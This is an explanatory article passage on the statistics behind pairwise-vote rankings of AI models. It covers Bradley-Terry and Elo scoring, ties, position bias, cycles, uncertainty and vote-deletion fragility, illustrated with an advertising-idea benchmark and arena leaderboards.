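There is usually no direct formula for the best weights, so software approaches them in steps. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by users' choices between data analyses, mentions two common families of methods, one of them named after Zermelo. A simple version starts with every weight at 1 and repeats one update:

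new weight = old weight × actual wins / expected wins

With equal weights, A should win half of its 220 comparisons, or 110. It won 135, so its weight rises to 135/110, or 1.23. B should win 550 and won 680, so its weight rises to 1.24. C's falls to 0.66. The software then works out the expected wins again from the new weights. Rescaled so that C always has a weight of 1, the steps look like this:

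| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 1.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 1.97 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 1 |

B is narrowly ahead after the first step because that step treats all opponents as equally strong, so it ranks the models by average win rate. From the second step on, B's wins over C count for less, and A takes the lead.

The final weights reproduce all three head-to-head win rates exactly because the example was built that way. Real votes don't fit as neatly. For the product videos, the fitted strengths imply that Veo should beat Kling about 58% of the time, but evaluators picked Veo 64% of the time. The pair received only 36 votes, so chance could easily explain the difference.

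If every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the models in the same order as their average win rates. For the four video models, fitting Bradley-Terry therefore gives a scale and predictions but doesn't change the ranking. The fit matters most on sites where some models appear more often than others or are mostly paired with strong opponents.

The method has two requirements. A chain of comparisons must connect all the models, because if two groups are never compared, the votes can't show which is stronger. Each model also needs at least one win and one loss. If a model has won every vote, raising its strength always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. DSArena uses a regularised fit, which penalises extreme strengths to keep them finite.

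### Elo-style scores

Most public rankings convert strengths to the scale used in chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one:

difference in points = 400 × log10(a/b)

In the example, A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 120. The gap of 0.45 between Bhat and colleagues' best and worst models is about 78 points. Converting to points changes neither the order nor the predictions, although a 78-point lead may sound more impressive than the equivalent win rate of 61%.

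Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's score doesn't change the predicted win rates, so analysts have to choose a reference point for the scale. Ameli and colleagues set the average strength to zero, while Chatbot Arena's published method fixes the score of one model. A score of 1,300 in one ranking therefore can't be compared with 1,300 in another.

### Running Elo updates

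A score on the chess scale can also come from a different procedure. In the original Elo system, each player has a current rating, and every game changes it:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability implied by the two current ratings, and K controls how far one game can move them. Contra uses this system for Creative Arena. Every model starts at 1500, K is 32, and both models' ratings change after every battle. Each model has one overall rating and another for each category of work.

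In a first battle between two new models, each has an expected result of 0.5. The winner gains 16 points and goes to 1516, and the loser drops to 1484. If the loser then wins a rematch, it gains 17.5 points because it was the slight underdog. The more recent winner is then 3 points ahead, although each model has won once.

This effect can be much larger over many votes. Suppose A beats B 120–80, as in the example. If all A's wins came first and all its losses afterwards, B would end more than 500 points ahead. If the losses came first, A would end more than 600 points ahead. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 70-point lead in both cases because it uses only the totals.

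Votes don't normally arrive in such extreme sequences, but even a random order leaves the ratings quite noisy. If A and B met only each other and A won 60% of the time, the gap between their ratings would fluctuate around 70 points with a standard deviation of roughly 75. B would be ahead about a fifth of the time. More votes wouldn't reduce these swings, because with K fixed at 32 the latest battles always have the same influence. A smaller K would steady the ratings, but new models would take longer to reach their proper place.

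Giving more weight to recent games makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change. *Chatbot Arena* and similar sites moved to the Bradley-Terry model partly for this reason. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which used public votes to rank models in Basque, cites Bradley-Terry's stable scores and its assumption that performance stays constant. Creative Arena's ratings are easy to update and explain, but small gaps between them mean little. Contra could fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same battles so that the ratings no longer depend on the order of the battles.

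### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. Analysts can drop ties, count a tie as half a win for each model, or use an extended formula that predicts ties as well as wins.

Bhat and colleagues exclude ties, estimating each model's strength only from comparisons in which the voter chose a better response. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, paid 484 people to ask six AI systems spoken questions and collected 7,500 votes, with "no preference" as an option. They count ties as half wins, as does Chatbot Arena's published method.

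The best-known extended formula is Roger Davidson's, from 1970. It adds a number, ν, for how readily voters declare a tie:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

When ν is zero, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. For a given ν, ties are most likely between models of equal strength. An older extension, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes instead that voters declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below some threshold:

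P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

Here ν is 1 if there are no ties and grows as the threshold rises.

To see how much the choice matters, take the 100 voters from the earlier example, of whom 36 preferred A, 24 preferred B and 40 had no preference. The four treatments give A these leads:

| Treatment of ties | Odds of A over B | A's lead in Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.50 | 70 |
| Half a win each | 1.27 | 42 |
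| Davidson (ν = 1.36) | 1.50 | 70 |
| Rao and Kupper (ν = 2.37) | 1.33 | 50 |

All four methods put A ahead, but its lead ranges from 42 to 70 points on the same votes. With only two models, Davidson's formula gives the same lead as dropping the ties. With more models, the leads can differ because a high share of ties between two models then counts as evidence that they are close.

Dropping ties shows only which model wins when people have a preference. Counting ties as half wins gives a better idea of how often a user would notice a difference. Half wins would suit Bhat and colleagues' ballot less well, because "too similar" doesn't mean "equally good".

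Davidson's formula uses all the answers, but it assumes that one value of ν works for every pair of models. When Ameli and colleagues applied both extensions to votes from Chatbot Arena, the errors in the predicted ties were above 10%. They then let the tendency to tie differ between pairs, with each model contributing to it, and cut the errors by a factor of about a hundred. Predictions of wins and losses improved by a similar amount. Millions of votes are enough to estimate these contributions, but a benchmark with about 92 votes per pair has much less data for doing so.

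### A term for order effects

Analysts can extend the formula in the same way to estimate how much an output gains from its position. In their study of advertisements in chatbot answers, Ai and colleagues add a number, δ, to the strength of the version on the left. Leaving ties aside, the formula becomes:

P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θleft − θright + δ))

Position has no effect if δ is zero, while a positive δ gives the left-hand output an advantage unrelated to its content. Ai and colleagues combine this term with Davidson's formula to jointly estimate the strengths, the order effect and the tendency to tie.

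Suppose A and B are compared 180 times. A wins 100 of the 150 comparisons in which it appears on the left and 15 of the 30 in which it appears on the right. Its plain win rate is 115 out of 180, or 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 99 points. But A's odds of winning are 2 to 1 on the left and 1 to 1 on the right. In the formula, A's strength gives it odds of 1.41, which are multiplied by 1.41 when it is on the left and divided by 1.41 when it is on the right. Without the position effect, A would win 59% of the time and lead by 60 points.

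Randomizing positions already corrects for most of the position bias. If A had appeared equally often on each side and kept its win rate for each side, its plain win rate would have been 58%, very close to the corrected figure. The slight preference for the left-hand version in Ai and colleagues' study corresponds to a δ between 0.03 and 0.04, or about 6 points. Including δ is more useful when chance or bad design has put one model on the favored side too often. Analysts can also add terms for other features, such as answer length.

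### What one strength per model assumes

In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 3 to 1. This lets a site predict the outcome for two language models that have never met, but the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a language model's special advantage over one particular rival.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They grouped pairs by how closely the two models were related and checked whether the votes in each group were more lopsided than the scores implied. For versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times the predicted value, which turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation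 and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

One example is Llama 3, which Meta released in a large and a small size. Results against other models implied that the large one would beat the small one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decided votes between the two. Bakshi and colleagues think the large model won more often than predicted because two similar answers share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, while votes between unrelated models depend more on taste. Pairs with more similar wording also had more decisive votes, which fits this explanation.

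The size of the effect depends partly on how ties are treated. For versions of one model, the factor falls from 1.37 to 1.21 with Davidson's formula and to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win for each side. Versions of one model also tie more often than unrelated models, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. A newer set of 135,634 votes showed an effect in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive for each group separately.

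Correcting for all this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the simple model is still adequate for ranking. It is less reliable for deciding whether to replace a language model with its successor. Bhat and colleagues' benchmark includes two versions of Claude Sonnet and several of Gemini. An agency choosing between two of these versions should look at the direct votes between them as well as the scores, even though each pair has few direct votes.

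The fitted order can also disagree with the direct results. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) constructs a case in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its loss to A. A majority of votes favors A over each of the others, but collecting more votes would not correct the ranking.

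Xing attributes this to voters noticing some differences more easily than others. B may beat C by a wide margin because C has an obvious flaw, while A's advantage takes careful reading to appreciate. An advertising idea that depends on a subtle observation about customers could suffer this way against one with an obvious joke. The votes alone can't show whether this has happened, since a result near 50% can mean either that two ideas are equally good or that the difference between them is hard to see.

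### Cycles

The rule cannot hold when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A would have to be both stronger and weaker than C. The software still returns a ranking. If each model in the cycle beats the next 60–40, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair, although no pair is even.

With unequal numbers of votes, the result can be more misleading. Suppose that C had beaten A 15–5 in their 20 comparisons in the earlier example, instead of losing 5–15. The fit would still put A first, with weights of about 2.4, 1.9 and 1 for A, B and C, because the other 1,100 votes would outweigh these 20. It would predict that A beats C 70% of the time, although A had won only 25% of their comparisons. Readers couldn't detect this conflict from the final scores alone, which is a good reason to publish the head-to-head table alongside them.

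Votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one art director ranks the ideas from A, B and C in that order, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if voters' preferences are random, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real voters agree with one another more than random ones do, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

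Cycles can also come from too few votes. If three models are equally good, the majority in each pair is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations of results form a cycle. Sixteen models make 560 groups of three, so a benchmark of closely matched models can easily show dozens of cycles by chance alone.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows how cycles can disappear as data accumulate. Its eight models played Werewolf, a game of bluffing and deduction, so the results are game wins rather than human votes. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average. Samples as large as the full set averaged 0.05 cycles, and the full set of 31,472 games contained none.

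The best evidence on human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, and it measures how far the votes depart from what model strengths can explain instead of counting cycles. If strengths explained the votes perfectly, the log-odds of winning would add up to zero around any loop of models. Xing tested this on 15,001 decided votes covering 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of strengths could account for it. In votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2%. The excess was largest for coding requests.

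This is reasonable evidence that some of the cyclic pattern is real, but the pattern is small. Xing also notes that it could result from combining different voters and requests, not only from limited attention. Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of votes. Their more flexible models, which allow cycles, predicted votes not used for fitting almost no better than models that don't.

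AI judges produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them in all four groups of three models it tested, whether or not it required a minimum margin for a win.

None of these studies looked at advertising ideas. Art directors may disagree more sharply in their tastes than people who ask a chatbot for help with code, which would make cycles more common. But the strengths in Bhat and colleagues' ranking are so close together that telling a real cycle from a chance one would take far more than 92 votes per pair.

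## How certain the ranking is

The strengths in a ranking are estimates. If Bhat and colleagues had recruited a different 678 advertising professionals, the votes would have differed a little and some of the 16 models would have swapped places. The number of votes and the way organisers collected them determine how much the order could change.

### Standard errors and sample size

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited number of similar votes would give. For a win rate p from n independent votes, it is:

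standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model wins 55 of 100 decided comparisons against another model, the standard error of its win rate is about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives roughly 45% to 65%. If organisers repeated the 100 comparisons many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. The interval here includes 50%, so the two models could easily be equally good.

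Halving a standard error takes four times as many votes, so small differences take many votes to detect. The table shows how many decided votes between two models a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one between equal models.

| True head-to-head win rate | Decided votes needed |
|---|---|
| 61% | about 160 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

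The figures come from this formula:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Only the best and worst models in the advertising benchmark are as far apart as 61%.

### How far chance alone spreads 16 models

In the text of their paper, Bhat and colleagues give no standard errors or confidence intervals for the strengths, but they warn that the order of the models within subgroups may be unstable. The published vote counts are enough to calculate the missing figures roughly.

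The 11,012 votes come to about 92 per pair of models, so each head-to-head win rate has an interval of plus or minus 10 points. At that sample size, a test would detect a true win rate of 61% only slightly more than half the time. The strengths (θ) are more precise because each one is estimated from all of a model's comparisons, about 1,376. The standard error is about 0.05 for each θ and about 0.07 for the difference between two models.

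If all 16 models were equally good, their fitted strengths would still differ by chance. The highest and lowest of 16 random values from a normal distribution are on average 3.53 standard deviations apart, so the gap between the top and bottom models would average a little over 0.18. It would exceed 0.25 only about one time in 20. Bhat and colleagues observed a gap of 0.45, so the models are not all equally good.

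Part of that gap comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the old baseline, which scored −0.27. The top score of 0.18 is about twice what the best of 16 equally good models would typically score by luck. We can therefore be fairly confident that the leading model is better than the average of the field, but much less confident that it is better than the model in second place. Neighbours in the ranking are 0.03 apart on average, less than half the standard error of the difference between two scores. Reliably separating two models that close would take about half a million votes in total.

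The rankings for single types of brief are even weaker. Each type has only a third of the votes, and with that few, 16 equally good models would show a gap of about 0.32 between the highest and lowest by chance alone. Bhat and colleagues write that the gap they found "rarely exceeds 0.3", so it is usually no larger than chance would produce.

However, the 0.3 figure is hard to reconcile with the overall gap of 0.45. A model's overall strength is roughly the average of its strengths on the three types of brief, so the best and worst models overall must be at least 0.45 apart on at least one type. The lower figure may leave out GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the paper doesn't say so.

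We can check this method on the smallest group of voters, non-binary participants, who cast 128 votes. With that few votes, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 between the highest and lowest estimated strengths of 16 equally good models. The reported strengths have the same spread, from about −0.85 to 0.85. Bhat and colleagues also attribute these extreme scores to sampling noise.

The calculation assumes that every pair received the same number of votes, that no draws or skips need removing and that the votes are independent, which is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. Uneven pairing would make the strengths less precise. The paper doesn't say whether the 11,012 votes include the answers "too similar" and "not sure". If those made up a fifth of the total, the gaps expected from chance would rise to 0.21 overall and 0.36 for one type of brief.

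### Votes that are not independent

Votes from one person tend to be related, since an art director who loves wordplay may keep choosing the model that uses it most. Votes on the same brief can be related too. If a model happens to produce a dull idea for IKEA, nearly everyone who sees it will vote against it, but they are all reacting to the same attempt.

Statisticians estimate the damage with a design effect, the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance:

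design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of votes in each group and r is the correlation between two votes in the same group. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

In the advertising benchmark, a typical person cast 16 votes and judged each model about twice. If one person's votes on the same model had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of that model's win rate would be less than 3% larger than if the votes were independent. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, each evaluator made about 212 judgements on four models and saw each model about 106 times, so the same correlation would make the standard error 2.5 times as large. The true correlations are unknown, but the comparison shows why recruiting more people usually helps more than asking the same people for more votes.

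In Bhat and colleagues' study, repeated briefs may add more uncertainty to the ranking than repeated voters. Each model appeared in between four and five votes per brief. If voters always saw the same stored answer from a model, and votes on that answer had a correlation of 0.2, the gap expected from chance would grow from 0.18 to 0.24 overall and from 0.32 to 0.42 for one type of brief. Bhat and colleagues don't say whether each model wrote one answer per brief or several.

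*The Human Creativity Benchmark* gives Veo 3.1 a win rate of 63.9% against Kling 3.0, but this result is uncertain because it appears to rest on only 36 votes. If the votes are independent, the interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 78%. If voters had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 13% of the time.

The 36 votes are also unlikely to be independent, since they probably come from six people who each judged six briefs. If any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 36 votes would provide only as much information as 18 independent votes. According to the benchmark's paper, the small group of participants limits the statistical significance of its results.

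No model led at all three stages in any kind of work, but some of the changes of leader for landing pages, desktop apps and product videos may be noise. The paper's Friedman tests check whether the four models' ratings differ by more than chance would explain. For these three kinds of work, the tests found significant differences at the first stage but not at the mock-up or correction stages. The tests use the evaluators' ratings from 1 to 5 rather than their pairwise votes, so they are only indirect evidence about the win rates.

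### Resampling by person and by brief

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. In its basic form it works like this:

1. From the list of votes, draw a new list of the same length at random. Some votes will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the new list.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or so.
4. For each model, take the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores.

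*WorldJen* (2026) used 1,000 resamples of this kind to rank six video models from 2,696 votes. The intervals of three models overlapped, and the paper treats them as tied. But all the votes came from seven people, about 385 each. Resampling single votes shows how the ranking might change if the same seven people voted again, but not how it might change with different voters.

To learn whether the ranking would hold for new people, analysts can resample people instead of votes. In the advertising benchmark, they would draw 678 people at random with replacement, include all of a person's votes each time that person was drawn, and refit the model. To learn whether the ranking would hold for new briefs, they would draw 300 briefs in the same way. They might draw whole brands instead, because the three briefs for one brand may have something in common.

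Analysts can account for variation in both people and briefs by drawing each at random with replacement and multiplying the counts. If a draw includes a person twice and a brief three times, that person's vote on that brief counts six times. This tends to give slightly wide intervals, which is better than far too narrow ones. No method works well with only five or six people, because so few can't show how much professionals differ.

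The choice of unit depends on what the ranking is for. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) calculates separate sets of rank intervals using questions, subjects and rewordings of the prompt as units. An agency choosing a model for future campaigns will use it on briefs it hasn't written yet, so it should want intervals that allow for new briefs as well as new voters.

Outsiders often can't do this resampling. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data do not identify voters, although one person may have cast several votes. The description of the released vote file from *The Human Creativity Benchmark* lists each evaluator's main skill but doesn't mention an ID for each person. Publishing an anonymous number for each voter would solve the problem with almost no effort.

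Large sites can replace the bootstrap with a formula. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, compared bootstrap intervals with "sandwich" intervals, which a formula calculates from the scatter of the votes around the fitted model. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and narrower in large ones. The site's current ranking code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also uses a formula. This and other improvements made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

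### Testing 120 pairs at once

A test with a 5% error rate will wrongly find a difference in one of every 20 pairs of equal models. Among 16 equal models, which form 120 pairs, that would mean six false differences on average. A reader who looked only at the most striking results would find mostly errors.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 120 pairs, each test has to meet a threshold of about 0.04% instead of 5%. With 92 votes per pair, a model would need to win at least 68% of the votes to pass, well above the best model's 61% against the worst.

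Comparing the models' strengths works better because the strengths pool all the votes. With a correction for comparing every pair, two models must differ in strength by about 0.25 to be distinguished, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. For one type of brief, they must differ by about 0.44.

Even very large tests leave some neighbours in a ranking too close to separate. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, compared nine language models that had each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points. The correction covered all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight neighbouring pairs, which is right because nobody knows which models will be neighbours until the results are in.

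*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions. It argues that claims about ranking need both a correction for multiple comparisons and a question-by-question analysis, so that a hard question counts equally against every model. Pairwise votes on creative work already compare outputs written for the same brief, but rankings based on them still need the correction for multiple comparisons.

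A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* shows that when analysts ignore any difference in accuracy below two percentage points, models whose ranks had been clearly separate overlap. An agency could set a similar margin and ignore any advantage smaller than, say, 52 wins in 100.

### Ranges for ranks

Analysts can turn the corrected intervals for all the differences into a range of possible ranks for each model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) then counts the resolved pairs. Among 16 models, one with three others resolved as better and five resolved as worse can rank no higher than fourth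 and no lower than eleventh.

These ranges can be very wide. Suppose the 16 strengths in the advertising benchmark were evenly spaced from 0.18 down to −0.27. With a threshold of 0.25, the top model could rank anywhere from first to ninth, and the eighth-place model anywhere from first to last. The real strengths are not evenly spaced, so the actual ranges will differ, but numbering the models from 1 to 16 implies far more precision than the votes provide.

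In December 2025, Arena began to publish two figures for each model. The raw rank is the model's place in the list of scores, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best rank to the worst that the confidence intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

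The example in *Arena-Rank* uses ten models from 2025. The table shows five of them, with rank spreads calculated from all ten published intervals.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2–6 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–9 |
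| 8 | Grok 3 (preview) | 1071 | 1064–1079 | 3–10 |

Only first place is settled. The second model's interval is more than twice as wide as the first's, so its score is much less precise.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule can hide a clear difference. The March preview of Gemini and the preview of Grok 3 have overlapping spreads of 2–6 and 3–10, but their confidence intervals don't overlap, and the 27-point gap between their scores is about three standard errors. Scores and confidence intervals are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

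The intervals in this example extend 1.96 standard errors each way, so they aren't corrected for the number of models. Requiring two models' intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between the models directly. This partly compensates for the missing correction, but it can't fully do so with hundreds of models and tens of thousands of pairs.

More votes narrow the interval around a score but don't remove bias. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. The extra votes narrowed the intervals, but they were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula to correct for both biases. Without this correction, the extra votes would have narrowed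 the intervals around the wrong scores.

### When a few votes decide the leader

In August 2025, researchers at MIT and IBM found that deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first (Huang, Shen and colleagues, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

Testing every set of deletions would take too long, so Huang and colleagues used a shortcut. They started with the pairs of models whose scores were closest and estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap. They then removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's lead, refitted the Bradley-Terry model and checked whether the order had changed. The refit confirmed every change they report. The shortcut can miss some sets of votes, so the minimum number of deletions needed to change the order may be even lower than they found.

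Surprising results affect scores the most. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves its score nine times as far as a win would. In the two votes from Chatbot Arena, a version of GPT-4 in second place lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it into first.

Arena's earlier method let models share first place when their confidence intervals overlapped, so Huang and colleagues also counted how many votes they would have to delete to change which models were in first place.

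| Source of votes | Total votes | Deletions that change the top model | Deletions that change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed in the other four sets of votes in the table. Basketball rankings were also fragile in the worst case, since deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

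A lead that depends on a small percentage of the votes is less alarming than it sounds, because even a statistically significant lead can be that small. Suppose two models receive 10,000 votes and one wins by 5,098 to 4,902, which is just enough for significance at the 5% level. Deleting 196 of the winner's votes, or about 2% of all votes, would erase its lead. With a million votes, deleting only 0.2% would erase a barely significant lead, because more votes make smaller leads detectable.

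The two deletions in Chatbot Arena mainly show that the top two models were almost level. The results for groups in first place are more worrying, because confidence intervals are supposed to keep readers from overinterpreting a close result.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert voters and carefully designed questions. This is plausible, but MT-bench also had only six models and far fewer votes, both of which would tend to raise the percentage regardless of who voted. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

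Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026) that many of the influential votes may have been mistakes, such as a wrong click. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are and having people review the answers. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who was not involved in the study, called common methods for combining preferences "very fragile". The article includes no reply from Arena.

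In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it extended the removal of duplicate votes to images and video. Arena reported that the January update, which also applied other filters more consistently, barely changed the rankings. Filters like these can catch careless or dishonest users, but they can't detect a single misclick by a careful user.

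Unusual votes are harder to interpret in creative work than in maths. A vote for a wrong answer to a maths question is probably a mistake, but an art director who picks an unpopular campaign idea may have different taste. Deleting such votes would make the ranking look more certain than professional opinion is. In the advertising benchmark, neighbouring models are 0.03 apart on average, and deleting about 11 of the 92 direct votes between two neighbours would typically be enough to swap their places.

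## What practitioners' votes showed about advertising ideas

When Bhat and colleagues combined the votes on all three types of brief, DeepSeek Chat came first with a strength of 0.18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Reasoner came next, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last with −0.27. At these strengths, DeepSeek Chat would win 61% of its decided comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most pairs of models had head-to-head win rates between 45% and 55%.

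The voting ran for four weeks from 10 June 2025, according to Springboards' press release *World’s first LLM benchmark for creativity finds AI tools are more similar* (2025). Newer models have since replaced all 16, and Springboards' 2026 product announcements don't mention a second edition. The results therefore don't show which model an agency should use now, but they are still good evidence of what happens when professionals vote on one-sentence ideas.

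The leaders changed with the type of brief.

| Type of brief | Top three | Models that did less well |
|---|---|---|
| *Insights* | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| *Ideas* | DeepSeek Chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| *Wild Ideas* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4.5 Preview | Qwen3, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The gaps between models on each type of brief were about as large as chance would produce among equal models, so they are little evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at provocation or GPT-4o at observation. DeepSeek Chat's place in the top three every time is more impressive, but if all 16 models were equally good, there would still be about a one in ten chance that some model did the same.

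### Choosing for fit

Bhat and colleagues advise agencies to "choose for fit, not rank". They would give more weight to cost, speed, safety controls and how well a model keeps to a brand's voice, and they suggest testing models with the staff who will use them.

A rough calculation supports this advice. If the appeal of each model's ideas follows a bell curve, and the curves are equally wide, a 61% win rate puts DeepSeek Chat's average idea about 0.4 standard deviations above GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The better of two ideas from one model is on average 0.56 standard deviations above that model's average. An agency would therefore gain slightly more by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo twice and keeping the better idea than by switching to DeepSeek Chat and asking once.

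This assumes that the agency can tell which idea is better and that the uncertainty in the votes comes entirely from differences between ideas. If half of it came from the voters, the two options would be about equal. Either way, asking again and picking the better idea matters about as much as the choice between the best and worst models in the benchmark.

The advice is less certain for longer work. It depends on why the scores were so close, which could have several explanations other than the models being equally creative.

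### Why the scores might be so close

The outputs were very short, so the models had little room to develop a thought. Organisers could test the effect of length by asking each model for the same idea in a sentence and on a full page, then having the same people vote on both versions.

The models also received the same standing instructions. These set the format, described the model as a "world-class brand strategist" whose thinking was "strategic, surprising, and never cliché", and suggested where to look for ideas, such as human behaviour, cultural shifts and the conventions of a product category. Such detailed guidance may help weaker models more than stronger ones, and it may hide differences in how the models would answer a plainer request. Using the same instructions is fair, but an agency that writes separate instructions for each model could find larger gaps between them.

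Inconsistent voting would narrow the scores too. If half the votes were effectively random, because voters were in a hurry or liked neither idea, an overall win rate of 61% would mean that the better model won 72% of the other votes. Differences in taste are harder to spot. A 61% win rate could mean that every art director slightly prefers one model, or that 61% of them firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other. In the second case, the choice of model matters a great deal to each agency, even though the ranking makes it look unimportant.

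Finally, the models may really be alike. Pip Bingemann, the chief executive of Springboards and one of the benchmark's authors, says in the press release that models end up close together because they are built to give the most probable answer. Springboards also cites an experiment by Liwei Jiang and colleagues in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the great majority of the 1,250 metaphors compared it to a river.

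*Design Creativity Bench* (Dey, 2026) found a similar pattern in user-interface design. Different models' designs for the same brief resembled each other more than they resembled human work. Pairs of designs from different models scored 0.592 for distinctness, while pairs of one human and one model design scored 0.764.

Springboards has a commercial interest in this explanation. In April 2026 it launched Flint, a language model that it trained to give more varied answers than rival models and offers only on its own platform. The claim that sameness caused the narrow spread therefore needs independent evidence, though Springboards' interest is no reason to doubt the votes themselves. The share of voters who answered "too similar" would help, but Bhat and colleagues don't report it.

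### A contest with much wider gaps

Professional votes don't always produce close results. In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes on work for 33 real client briefs from Contra's freelance marketplace, such as requests for small-business websites. The 17 entrants were 16 AI systems and a set of human reference designs.

| Entrant | Average win rate | 95% interval | Elo-style score |
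|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | 90% | 86–92% | 1931 |
| Human reference designs | 74% | 71–78% | 1739 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | 69–76% | 1713 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 61–70% | 1638 |
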